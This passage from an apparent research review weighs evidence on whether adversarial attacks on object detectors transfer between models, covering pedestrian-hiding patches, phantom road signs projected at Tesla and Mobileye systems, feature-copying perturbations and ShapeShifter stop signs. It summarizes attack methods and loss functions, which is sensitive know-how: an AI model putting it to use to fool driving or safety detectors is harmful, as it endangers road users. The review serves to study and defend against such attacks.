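The attacks compared with *AdvSerial* were all vanishing attacks, and most barely worked on any of these detectors. *AdvSerial* did much better on two of them but failed on YOLOv12, whose backbone uses attention. Precision stayed above 91% throughout, so where *AdvSerial* transferred, it mostly caused missed detections and few false ones. This is good evidence that the vanishing effect itself transferred, at least for the pedestrians the attack hid.

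Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Their attack, TriPatch, lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, pulls those boxes away from the pedestrian, and penalizes overlap among the highest-scoring boxes to disrupt NMS. They tested every pairing of eight detectors on two datasets. mAP fell below 45% in every pairing, with each detector's output on clean images counted as 100%.

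The paper's results table puts the victim detectors in the rows, but its text puts them in the columns, so we can't tell which direction of transfer each figure describes. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on INRIA, one direction left 1.15% and the other 44.25%. The ambiguity matters less on COCO, where the same pair gave 11.23% and 13.96%.

Yan and colleagues also report no results for a grey or random patch. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a plain grey patch lowered the detectors' average precision by between 20% and 42%, so some of TriPatch's effect probably comes from occlusion alone. Some may also come from boxes that moved but didn't disappear, since the attack deliberately displaces them. The results support the broad claim that patches meant to hide people transfer between many detectors, but they can't show how often the people went undetected.

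### Faint noise often fails to transfer

Results for whole-image perturbations fit the threshold argument much less well. In Chow and colleagues' transfer test, untargeted TOG perturbations from Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD300, although the two detectors share a type of backbone. If almost any damage to shared features were enough, the attack should have transferred easily between them.

Chow and colleagues ran three other attacks from the same Faster R-CNN. DAG and RAP hardly transferred either, leaving SSD300 at 75.15 and 75.77. UEA did far better:

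| Victim | No attack | TOG | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 79.47 | 51.92 |
| YOLOv3 (smaller backbone) | 71.84 | 68.60 | 31.88 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 75.80 | 47.08 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 78.09 | 47.66 |

UEA's perturbations were much easier to see than TOG's. Its largest change to a colour value was 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 11 times TOG's limit of 0.031. On a similarity index where 1 means identical images, UEA scored 0.652 and TOG 0.862. Chow and colleagues attribute UEA's better transfer to this distortion. But UEA also differs from TOG in training its perturbations to corrupt the backbone's features as well as the detector's labels.

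A later attack suggests that visible distortion is unnecessary. Ding, Chen and colleagues also attack the backbone's features in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), with a perturbation budget of only 5/255. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.1 to 4.9. YOLOX, another one-stage detector, was the most resistant of the seven victim models, and its mAP fell from 71.7 to 14.4.

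Ding and colleagues also ran TOG as a baseline, and it transferred far better than in Chow and colleagues' test. Attacks made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.1 to 17.3, despite a smaller perturbation budget. Ding and colleagues ran TOG for 200 steps instead of 10, carried momentum between steps, and randomly resized the image during the attack. Their Faster R-CNN also had a different backbone, so the attack settings may not explain the whole difference. Still, Chow and colleagues' near-zero transfer seems to understate what a determined attacker can do with faint noise.

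None of these numbers measures vanishing, although people often quote mAP losses from untargeted attacks as if they did. The poor transfer in Chow and colleagues' table is therefore only indirect evidence against vanishing attacks. Their one transfer test of TOG's vanishing attack, on the photograph of a person and a bicycle, had mixed results.

### Transfer to DETR and its descendants

The threshold argument should apply to DETR too, since a low enough score also removes an object there. In *Corrupting Attention*, from August 2026, seven attacks computed on surrogates reduced DETR's score from 42.1 on clean images to between 6.0 and 28.6. These results don't really support the paper's description of the attacks as leaving DETR "largely intact".

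Yahn and colleagues took those scores from other papers, which used different budgets and numbers of steps. The 6.0 belongs to an attack called GARSDC, which they list as a surrogate attack in their table but describe in their text as an attack on the victim itself. Without it, the lowest score is 12.7. DETR therefore lost between about a third and 70% of its accuracy, mostly at a budget of 16/255, but was far from disabled.

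DINO, a descendant of DETR, held up better with a large transformer backbone called Swin-L. It scored 56.8 on clean images and between 42.3 and 50.7 under the five surrogate attacks with a reported result. But a Swin backbone doesn't protect a detector from every attack. Ding and colleagues' perturbations from Faster R-CNN lowered a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone from 65.6 to 7.7. They also lowered DETR from 62.3 to 0.4, about as far as a white-box attack would. The DETR and Faster R-CNN in that study both had ResNet-family backbones, and the study found that detectors with such backbones were especially likely to share weaknesses.

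A transfer test in *Corrupting Attention* also fits the threshold argument well. The attack scrambles the encoder's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image draws on the other parts. A perturbation computed on DETR lowered a DINO with the same type of backbone from 49.2 to 12.2, and one computed on DINO lowered DETR from 42.1 to 12.4. So an attack that targets no particular output or detection error badly damaged a second detector, though not necessarily by making objects vanish.

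The best evidence on vanishing attacks against transformer detectors is *AdvSerial*'s transfer from YOLO detectors to Deformable DETR. The highest success rate there is 62%, well above any rate in the same matrix for transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. On this evidence, a transformer detector isn't necessarily the harder target.

### Patches and faint noise are different tests

Patches and faint noise differ in training as well as in budget. An attacker usually trains a patch on thousands of images, so that it survives changes in size, angle and lighting, but fits faint noise to a single photograph. Such noise can fail after a simple resize. Chow and colleagues computed TOG perturbations for Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 2.64. When they shrank the same images to 300 by 300 for the same detector, mAP recovered to 50.15, compared with 65.33 without an attack. The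 failure of noise on another detector therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two detectors have few features in common.

Patches have the opposite problem, because the patch hides part of the person. In *Corrupting Attention*, DETR lost about 5% of its mAP to random noise at a budget of 8/255, far less than the detectors in Wu and colleagues' test lost to plain grey patches. Covering someone's chest helps a vanishing attack more than it would help an attack meant to produce a phantom truck or a particular wrong label. Patch results are therefore much more informative when reported with results for a plain patch of the same size, because the difference between the two shows the effect of the adversarial pattern.

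The patch experiments show that hiding an object can transfer, sometimes extremely well, but they also have the limitation that hardly any of them apply the same transfer test to a fabrication or mislabeling attack. The closest to a direct comparison here is Ding and colleagues' attack, which produces two kinds of error at once. Its loss weakens the strongest features, which tend to lie on the object, and strengthens the weaker ones around them. On the surrogate, many false boxes replace the original detection.

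Ding and colleagues report that on other detectors, the false boxes did not always appear but the original object always evaded detection, as the threshold argument predicts. However, they show only example images and do not count either error. They also describe the box around a large object breaking up into several smaller ones, which is a looser sense of evading detection than having no box at all.

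In another experiment, Ding and colleagues removed the random rotation, resizing and blurring from their attack. The loss then only suppressed features and no longer strengthened the ones nearby, and average mAP on the victim detectors rose from 3.9 to 19.5. They conclude that disturbing the area around the object matters for transfer. Such random changes usually help an attack transfer anyway, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But if they are right, the false boxes are a sign of what makes the attack transfer, and pure suppression is the weaker strategy.

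## The case that fabrication attacks transfer well

A pattern meant to hide a pedestrian has to counteract the coat, legs and face, which stay in the picture and still look like a person. An attacker who wants the detector to report a false object can put the pattern on bare road or an empty wall, where no real object's features compete with it.

On this view, fabrication attacks should transfer even if one detector recognizes dogs by their fur and another by their muzzles, because the attacker can supply both features with a picture of a dog. Any competent detector has been trained to report things that look like dogs, so a good enough picture should also work on detectors the attacker has never seen.

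### Any box, a chosen class, a chosen place

Papers use "fabrication" for goals that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is to produce an extra box of any class, anywhere in the image. Chow and colleagues' fabrication rate measures this, and such boxes may be enough for an attacker who only wants to slow the detector down. It is harder to produce a box of a particular class, such as a stop sign, and harder still to make the stop sign appear on a particular wall.

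Thousands of spare background boxes help an attacker less when the phantom object must have a particular class or location. If phantom labels fell evenly across the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, only one phantom in 20 would have the chosen label, and few of SSD's 8,732 boxes fit any given spot. A picture of the chosen object avoids this problem because it sets both the class and the location.

### Pictures of objects

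In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested fabrication attacks on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. Both treated a flat image shown for a split second as a real object, and a stop sign inserted into a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop. The attack needs no gradients and no surrogate model. The group's projected signs succeeded against seven road-sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time.

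The resemblance can be so loose that people overlook it. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, projected some traffic signs in the wrong colours and others onto the leaves of a tree, and a Mobileye 630 PRO read them all as real. They also changed a 35 to a 30 among the winning numbers in a lottery advertisement, because the device doesn't recognize 35 km/h signs. The device reported a 30 km/h limit when the advertisement was on the back of a car. It also reported a 50 km/h limit, from an unaltered number in the advertisement. These were demonstrations in a closed car park, without success rates.

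A more recent test compares several detectors. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, paint a stretched picture of a car on the road so that it looks upright from one viewpoint. Suppose the camera is at height H and the car should appear h tall at distance d. The line of sight over the car's roof then meets the road a further distance L away:

L = d · h / (H − h)

The painting has to cover that whole stretch, which is 12 metres long if the camera is 1.5 metres up and the object should appear 1 metre tall at a distance of 6 metres. For the object to appear 1.4 metres tall, the painting would have to be 84 metres long, so the method suits low objects seen from nearby.

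Shuvo and Hossain searched over distance, width and apparent height, using YOLOv2 to score each candidate, and tested the result on four other detectors in a driving simulator. They summed the success rate over distances from 3 to 9 metres and divided by the highest possible total:

| Victim | Share of the maximum | Distance at which peak success begins |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 8 m |
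| SSD | 0.54 | 7 m |
| YOLOv5 | 0.52 | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 0.27 | 6 m |

RetinaNet was also the worst of the four at ordinary detection, with a base accuracy of 65% to 75% compared with 85% to 95% for the others. Shuvo and Hossain attribute the weak result to this, which fits the argument from resemblance, since a detector that often misses real cars should often miss painted ones. But they didn't test a painted car made without the YOLOv2 search, which might have worked just as well. If so, the surrogate contributed nothing.

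These may not be adversarial attacks at all, because physical phantoms fool a detector with something a person would also recognize as a stop sign or a car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes projecting false lane lines onto a track, says that phantom attacks exploit a model's "intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". The detector correctly recognizes the stop sign on the billboard, as a driver would, but lacks the judgment to ignore it as part of an advertisement. Nassi's group could therefore build a defense from separate checks on a sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and depth, which cut the average success rate against the seven road-sign detectors to below 1%.

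The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters a great deal to the dispute about transfer, because pictures of objects work across detectors that share a task, even if they share no weaknesses. The evidence that fabrication transfers, to the right class and the right place, is strong if pictures count as attacks and much weaker if they don't.

### Stickers that don't look like stop signs

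The creation attack by Eykholt and colleagues uses a sticker with a visible pattern that a person would probably ignore. It is the counterpart of their disappearance attack on YOLOv2. Its loss first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. Once that confidence passes 0.2, the loss switches to raising the probability that the object is a stop sign. Because YOLOv2's threshold was only 0.1, a confidence of 0.2 and a probability just over 50% were enough for it to report a stop sign. During training, Eykholt and colleagues placed the sticker at random positions in the scene.

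They put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Their disappearance stickers had worked more often indoors, in videos that started from farther away.

The creation attack was also more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement. Eykholt and colleagues think this is because they simulated fewer changes in viewing conditions during training, and they stress that they spent much less time on this attack. Better training might fix this sensitivity. Still, the sensitivity to surroundings weakens the claim that an empty wall gives the attacker full control, because the detector's features also depend on what is around the sticker.

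There is no transfer test for these stickers. Their success on Faster R-CNN looks doubtful, because a box that just passes YOLOv2's threshold of 0.1 is far below the 0.8 that Faster R-CNN requires.

They also observed that in poor light, at sharp angles or from far away, the camera captured only a sign's overall shape, colour and lettering, and lost the fine detail of the perturbation. This favours pictures over patterns, because a picture of a stop sign consists largely of the features the camera still captures.

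### DPatch and the colours no camera records

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, pursued the strictest goal, making the detector report a chosen class at a chosen place. They pasted a square patch, 20 or 40 pixels wide, into the image and replaced the list of true objects with a single box exactly around the patch, labeled with the class they wanted. They then adjusted the patch's pixels over about 200,000 steps to lower the detector's training loss on that list. Because the list contains nothing else, the patch should also make the detector miss the real objects.

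A patch with the label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. The drop also transferred between detectors. A "person" patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and a patch trained on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's from 65.70 to 0.02. These scores mostly measure the loss of the real objects, because a single false detection in the corner of each image could not lower mAP that far. They would be just as low if the second detector had reported nothing, so they don't show that the false detection transferred.

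Placement was unreliable even on the surrogate. With a "bike" patch, Faster R-CNN gave the chosen label but put the boxes in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues counted this as a success because they mainly wanted to disable the detector, but it failed as an attempt to produce a chosen class at a chosen place.

A more serious problem, which Lee and Kolter (2019) found in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, is that Liu and colleagues never limited the patch to valid colour values. Their patches therefore included colours brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer or camera can reproduce. When Lee and Kolter applied the limit, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 55.4 to 39.6, little better than a random image. Their own untargeted patch, trained to raise the loss on the real objects, lowered mAP to 13.8.

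Even so, Lee and Kolter's tests give some support to fabrication. With full access to YOLOv3 and a patch limited to valid colours, the attack often still produced a high-confidence false detection at the patch, though it no longer suppressed the detections of other objects. Lee and Kolter suspect that the cell containing the patch dominates the loss, so suppressing other objects gains little once the detector reports the patch. They don't say how often the patch produced this result, and they didn't try it on a second detector.

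### Copying a dog's features into a faint perturbation

A faint perturbation cannot show the detector a dog. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called TFA, which tries to get the same effect by making the detector's internal features resemble those it computes for a real dog.

The attacker first runs the detector on the guided image, a photograph that contains the target object. The backbone turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a grid of numbers. Many channels have nothing to do with the target object, so TFA computes two sets of weights to pick out the ones that do.

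The class weight of a channel measures how much the "dog" score rises when the channel's values rise. It is the gradient of that score with respect to the channel, averaged over the grid, with negative results set to zero. The spatial weight of a position is the channel's own value there, again with negatives set to zero, since values tend to be much higher on objects than on background. Multiplying the two gives the final weight wᵢ for channel i, and the loss is:

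L = (1 / HW) · Σᵢ |wᵢ · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(guided))|²

Here vᵢ is channel i's feature map, H and W are the grid's dimensions, and the sum covers all channels and positions. Suppose a channel has a class weight of 2 and a value of 3 at the dog's muzzle, which gives a final weight of 6. If the attacked image has a value of 1 at the same position, the difference is −2 and the position adds (6 × −2)² = 144 before the division by HW. On the lawn behind the dog, where the channel's value is zero, the weight is also zero, so the attacked image's value for that channel doesn't affect L. The attacker lowers L with 80 signed steps of the same kind as TOG's, at a budget of 16/255.

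Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with each of eight target classes. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the target object with a confidence of at least 0.5. Their rule doesn't specify how closely the box has to match a chosen position, so the results are best read as rates for a chosen class. They also adapted TOG to raise objectness and the chosen class's score together, and ran ordinary TOG mislabeling for comparison. A second test used one universal perturbation per class on 200 images that had played no part in computing it:

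| Attack | Faster R-CNN, fitted to each image | YOLOv5, fitted to each image | Faster R-CNN, universal on new images | YOLOv5, universal on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFA fabrication | 42.1% | 99.8% | 42.6% | 78.8% |
| Adapted TOG fabrication | 17.2% | 0.2% | 22.5% | 0.9% |
| TOG mislabeling | 15.3% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fabrication is the better targeted attack. TFA is far ahead of TOG mislabeling, but the two differ in method as well as goal, so it is fairer to compare TOG fabrication with TOG mislabeling. With perturbations fitted to each image, fabrication is barely ahead on Faster R-CNN and behind on YOLOv5. The universal perturbations support their conclusion better, because on Faster R-CNN TOG fabrication still works on 22.5% of new images and mislabeling on almost none. One would expect this if a false object depends less on what is already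 in the scene.

The near-zero results for TOG fabrication on YOLOv5 also show how much the attack's exact goal matters. Chow and colleagues' version, which accepts any extra box, worked well on YOLOv3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raising objectness and raising a particular class's score require different pixel changes when both come from the same output layer. The adaptation may also be poor, because a white-box attack with a budget of 16/255 should achieve more than 0.2%.

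Zhang and colleagues tested each attack on the same detector that supplied the gradients, so these results don't show transfer between detectors. By "generalization" they mean success on new images. There are still reasons to expect some transfer. Ding and colleagues' attack also targets features, and it transferred well. When Zhang and colleagues amplified their universal perturbations, the outlines of birds, cats and people were recognizable, so even the faint version used in the attack partly depicts the object. A second detector might respond to these outlines, but their contrast would be only a few percent.

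Faster R-CNN struggled with that even when the attacker had its gradients. TFA's success rate there depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.8% | 48.3% |
| 8/255 | 8.0% | 96.1% |
| 16/255 | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| 20/255 | 51.0% | 99.9% |

At 8/255, the attack failed to create the chosen object on Faster R-CNN in more than 90% of attempts. A perturbation made on another detector would probably do worse, because it would have to raise a background box's score without having been optimized with Faster R-CNN's gradients. The success rate on YOLOv5 has much more room to fall in transfer.

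### Few recent measurements

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 count fabricated objects on an unseen detector. The clearest measurement is Shuvo and Hossain's, which involves a picture of a car. For faint noise, the evidence is little more than example images from Chow and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues, in which fabrication transferred only partly.

Some newer transfer tests use fabrication patches but don't measure whether fabrication transfers. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes computing DPatch patches on YOLOv3 and trying them on other detectors. It measured the change in the detectors' confidence in real objects, which doesn't show whether any of them detected the patch as an object.

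*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) covers patches that hide products, create false ones or change their labels on detectors for automated checkout. In its model-transfer test, success rates for the three most successful target classes reached at most 4.4%. Creation did better when the attacker could query the victim detector repeatedly and train a copy of it. In that setting, the creation attack scored 0.452 for its three best classes on the store's fruit detector, using a measure specific to that paper. Because the attacker had learned a good deal about the victim, the result is weak evidence for transfer to a detector the attacker has never seen.

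## The case that targeted mislabeling is inherently hard to transfer

A mislabeling attack has to work on a real object, whereas a fabrication attack can start from an empty wall. If the object is a stop sign, for example, the detector must stop labeling it as one but still report something there. The argument that this is inherently hard to transfer rests on how many conditions the attack must meet, how much models disagree about wrong labels, whether the surrounding scene makes a wrong label less likely, and how much detectors differ in the way they build and score boxes.

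### Three conditions at once

A targeted mislabeling attack succeeds only if the victim detector still outputs a box, the box still overlaps the object, and its label is the one the attacker chose from the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC or the 80 in COCO. If each condition holds independently in 60% of attempts, all three hold in about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A vanishing attack only has to remove the box, so if it does that in 60% of attempts, its success rate is 60%.

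The conditions are almost certainly not independent, though. A box can't stay in place unless it survives, so if 60% of all attempts leave a box in the right place, survival is already counted and the product is 36%. Other dependencies lower the figure. A perturbation with a strong effect on the victim is more likely to change the label but also more likely to destroy the box, while one with no effect leaves both unchanged. The attempts that keep the box may therefore be largely different from those that change the label.

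The starting rates matter just as much. If three independent conditions each held 90% of the time, all three would hold together 73% of the time, and mislabeling would transfer well. The label is probably the hardest condition to meet, as it was in Chow and colleagues' white-box tests. If the victim model's wrong labels were random, one in 19 would match the attacker's choice on PASCAL VOC and one in 79 on COCO.

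### Where classifiers agree and disagree

Image classifiers give a whole photograph one label, so researchers can use them to study mislabeling without boxes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on each of five networks and tested the results on the other four. Untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label, made the other networks misclassify 61% to 95% of the photographs. For the targeted attacks, they chose labels far in meaning from the true ones. The network used to create each attack gave the chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the photographs. The perturbations were already large, typically changing each colour value by about 23 out of 255, and larger ones didn't improve targeted transfer.

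*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a team that saw the same pattern on 1,000 images in a 2017 competition. The team's targeted attacks on single models lowered other models' accuracy but almost never made those models predict the chosen label.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible images where a network's label changes. They took a photograph of an anemone fish, changed it by varying amounts along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the label each of the five networks gave at every point of the resulting plane. The borders around "anemone fish" lined up closely, so a perturbation that crossed the border on one network usually crossed it on the others. Far beyond that border, the networks gave different labels, even the three from the same ResNet family. Across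 the whole plane, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

On this account, an untargeted attacker only has to leave a region whose outline the models share, while a targeted attacker has to reach a region that each model puts in a different place. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, but that alone can't explain the gap, because it should hinder untargeted attacks too. The plane is also only one slice through a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, and an attack can move outside it.

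Some of their other results suggest that the models' target regions do overlap. Close to the fish image, all three ResNets gave the same first wrong label, "orange". Perturbations computed on four networks at once made the fifth give the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the photographs. In a second plane, the fifth network's region for the chosen label was much smaller than the others' but had nearly the same centre.

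*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) also poses a difficulty for the explanation. It describes effective targeted attacks between models that have no labels in common. These attacks could not work unless the models shared some directions towards particular kinds of image content.

### More steps and a different loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that researchers had mostly stopped their targeted attacks too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They ran 300 steps at a budget of 16/255, randomly resizing the image, and compared two losses. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which shrinks to −0.01 when p reaches 0.99. The logit loss is −z, where z is the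 target's logit, so its slope stays at −1 for any p.

These are the shares of images that received the chosen label when ResNet-50 was the surrogate:

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

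Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to its constant slope. But their update uses only the sign of the gradient, and shrinking a gradient doesn't change its sign until it is small enough for rounding errors to matter. The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, which may matter more. Cross-entropy falls when the other classes' logits fall or the target's rises, while the logit loss depends only on the target's logit.

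The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the logit loss achieved a targeted success rate of at most 13.2% on any other network after 300 steps. The group also tested images computed on four networks at once against Google's commercial image-recognition service. The service returned the chosen label, or one close in meaning, for 18% of 100 images, and failed to return the true label for 51%. Causing the intended error was still harder than causing any error, though the gap had narrowed.

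When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the perturbation began to look like the target class. They conclude that targeted attacks transfer by adding features that many models, and people, associate with the target, whereas untargeted attacks can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. If so, targeted mislabeling that transfers between classifiers is much like fabrication, because in both the attacker adds a faint picture of the target.

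### Targeted transfer between classifiers in 2026

Rates have risen much further since. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many published attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and the same budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The table compares the logit loss with Everywhere and L2T, two attacks that transform the image before each gradient step. Everywhere is designed to bring out the target class in every part of the image. L2T was the most successful attack of this type in the benchmark.

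| Victim | Logit loss | Everywhere | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 10.5% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| ViT (transformer) | 2.4% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A chosen label can therefore transfer between ordinary classifiers about 80% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply differ in where wrong classes lie. The near-total failures of 2016 seem to have resulted mostly from weak attacks. But the rates depend heavily on the setup. The logit loss reached 62.7% on VGG-16 in Zhao and colleagues' test and 22.8% in this one, where it produced the chosen label only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate itself.

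Better attacks have barely raised targeted success against the adversarially trained model in the last row of the table, which learned to resist attacks by training on attacked images. Every targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded on it at most 0.3% of the time, except OPS, which scored 45.2%. That figure looks like a mistake, since OPS did worse than L2T on every undefended model. Untargeted attacks scored around 40% on the adversarially trained model, but Wang and colleagues counted every misclassification as a success, so much of that may be the model's ordinary error.

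Targeted attacks also transfer less often when the perturbation budget is smaller. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), an improved version of the logit attack made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen label 78.8% of the time at 16/255 and 44.8% at 8/255, which is about the budget of the TOG attacks. In the same paper, a surrogate with very light adversarial training usually produced more transferable attacks than an ordinary one.

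Success on classifiers doesn't carry over directly to detectors. A classifier can pick up the target class's features anywhere in the image, so Everywhere spreads them across the whole image. On a detector, the same perturbation might produce several small false objects around a stop sign that keeps its label. To change that label, the attacker needs the target class's features inside the sign's box, which usually has fewer pixels to work with than the whole image.

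### Whether the scene resists a wrong label

Detectors use some of an object's surroundings to recognize it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that YOLO labels a box using pixels both inside and outside it, although they consider it unsettled how useful the outside pixels are. If a detector has learned that boats rarely appear at road junctions, the junction might keep the score for "boat" low even when the attacker has successfully changed the sign.

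There is little direct evidence for this. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, found that attacks did better when they gave all the objects in a scene labels that commonly occur together. But an attack counted as a success only if it also passed a separate check, which rejected any combination of labels never seen together in the training photographs. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well each attack evades that check, and is weak evidence of how the detector itself uses context.

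One of their example photographs counts against the idea that targeted mislabeling is inherently hard to transfer. The attack was computed on Faster R-CNN and aimed to have chairs near a dining table labeled as a dog, a bus and a bird. The victim model, RetinaNet, detected all three, and only the added check rejected the result.

Cai and colleagues also noticed that mislabeling an object succeeded less often when they tried to give an overlapping neighbour a different label, so they gave both the same one. The neighbour's label may matter as context, or the two labels may require incompatible changes to the same pixels. A test could separate these explanations by placing the same object in scenes where it does and doesn't fit, targeting the same label in each, and leaving out the added check. Until someone runs that test, context is the weakest part of the structural explanation.

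### How a label change becomes a missed or extra box

Differences in how detectors propose and score boxes are a more convincing obstacle. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on stop signs that another group had designed to fool classifiers, and both detected them about as well as ordinary signs. The classifiers had received neatly cropped signs, but a detector has to find its own box, which is often off-centre, so an adversarial pattern must work at many positions within it. Detectors also place their boxes differently, so a pattern tuned to the surrogate's boxes may not fit the victim's.

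Class scoring adds another mismatch. In Faster R-CNN, the probabilities for the object classes and "background" add up to 1. Suppose an attack meant to turn a person into a dog partly succeeds against this detector, leaving "person" at 0.40, "dog" at 0.35 and everything else at a combined 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, neither label passes, so the person goes undetected.

YOLOv3 scores each class independently, so an attack that only partly works can leave "person" at 0.60 and "dog" at 0.58. With an objectness of 0.95, the final scores are 0.57 and 0.55, and both pass the confidence threshold. NMS deletes duplicates only within a class, so YOLOv3 reports both a person and a dog in the same place. The same partial change that makes one detector miss an object can therefore make YOLOv3 report an extra one.

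A two-stage victim can miss the object even earlier, at the region proposal stage. An attack computed on a one-stage detector has no loss term that preserves the victim's proposals. If the perturbation happens to stop the victim from proposing a region around the object, there is no box to relabel.

### ShapeShifter's stop signs

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, showed that a printed sign could fool a detector into reporting a chosen wrong object. They attacked a Faster R-CNN by lowering this loss:

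L = (1/m) · Σᵢ L_class(rᵢ, target) + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The sum covers the m regions rᵢ that the detector proposes, so the attack pushes all of them towards the target label at once. The second term penalizes differences from a real sign, and a smaller c allows a stronger, more visible pattern. At each step they placed the sign on a random background at a random size and angle, ran the proposal stage, and held the proposed regions fixed while they computed the gradient. They changed only the red part of the sign so people could still read it.

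They made one stop sign to pass as a person, one to pass as a sports ball, and one with no particular target, and photographed each from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Faster R-CNN's top label for the first sign was "person" in 87% of the photographs. For the second, it was "sports ball" in only 40%, though it was "stop sign" in just one photograph, and the detector reported a cake in eight. So even on the surrogate, printing and photographing the sign could change which wrong label it received.

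When the detector failed on a printed stop sign in videos from a moving car, it usually drew no box around the sign. It found the ordinary stop sign beside each printed one in every frame.

| Printed sign | Frames | Chosen label | Stop sign | Another label only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 0 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | none chosen | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

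The "person" pattern hid the stop sign from the detector in all but one frame, but made it label the sign a person in 47% of frames. Counting only missed stop signs would make both targeted attacks look almost perfect.

Chen and colleagues then ran seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of each sign. The table gives the number of photographs in which the detector reported no stop sign:

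| Detector | Person sign | Sports ball sign | Untargeted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-V2 (surrogate) | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| SSD, MobileNet-V2 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| SSD, Inception-V2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

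Across the seven victim detectors, the "person" sign hid the stop sign in 43% of cases, the "sports ball" sign in 29% and the untargeted sign in 3%. The patterns with a chosen label did more damage to other detectors than the untargeted pattern, the opposite of what would be expected from Liu and colleagues' classifier results. The group set the strength of each pattern by hand, which may account for some of the difference.

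These numbers don't measure same-effect transfer. A photograph counts the same whether the victim detector reported a person, a cake or nothing, so the results can't show how often it reported the chosen label. Chen and colleagues attributed the poor transfer to their attack's many small steps, since such attacks had transferred badly between classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' later results cast doubt on this explanation, because more steps usually improved transfer in their tests.

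### What the explanation predicts

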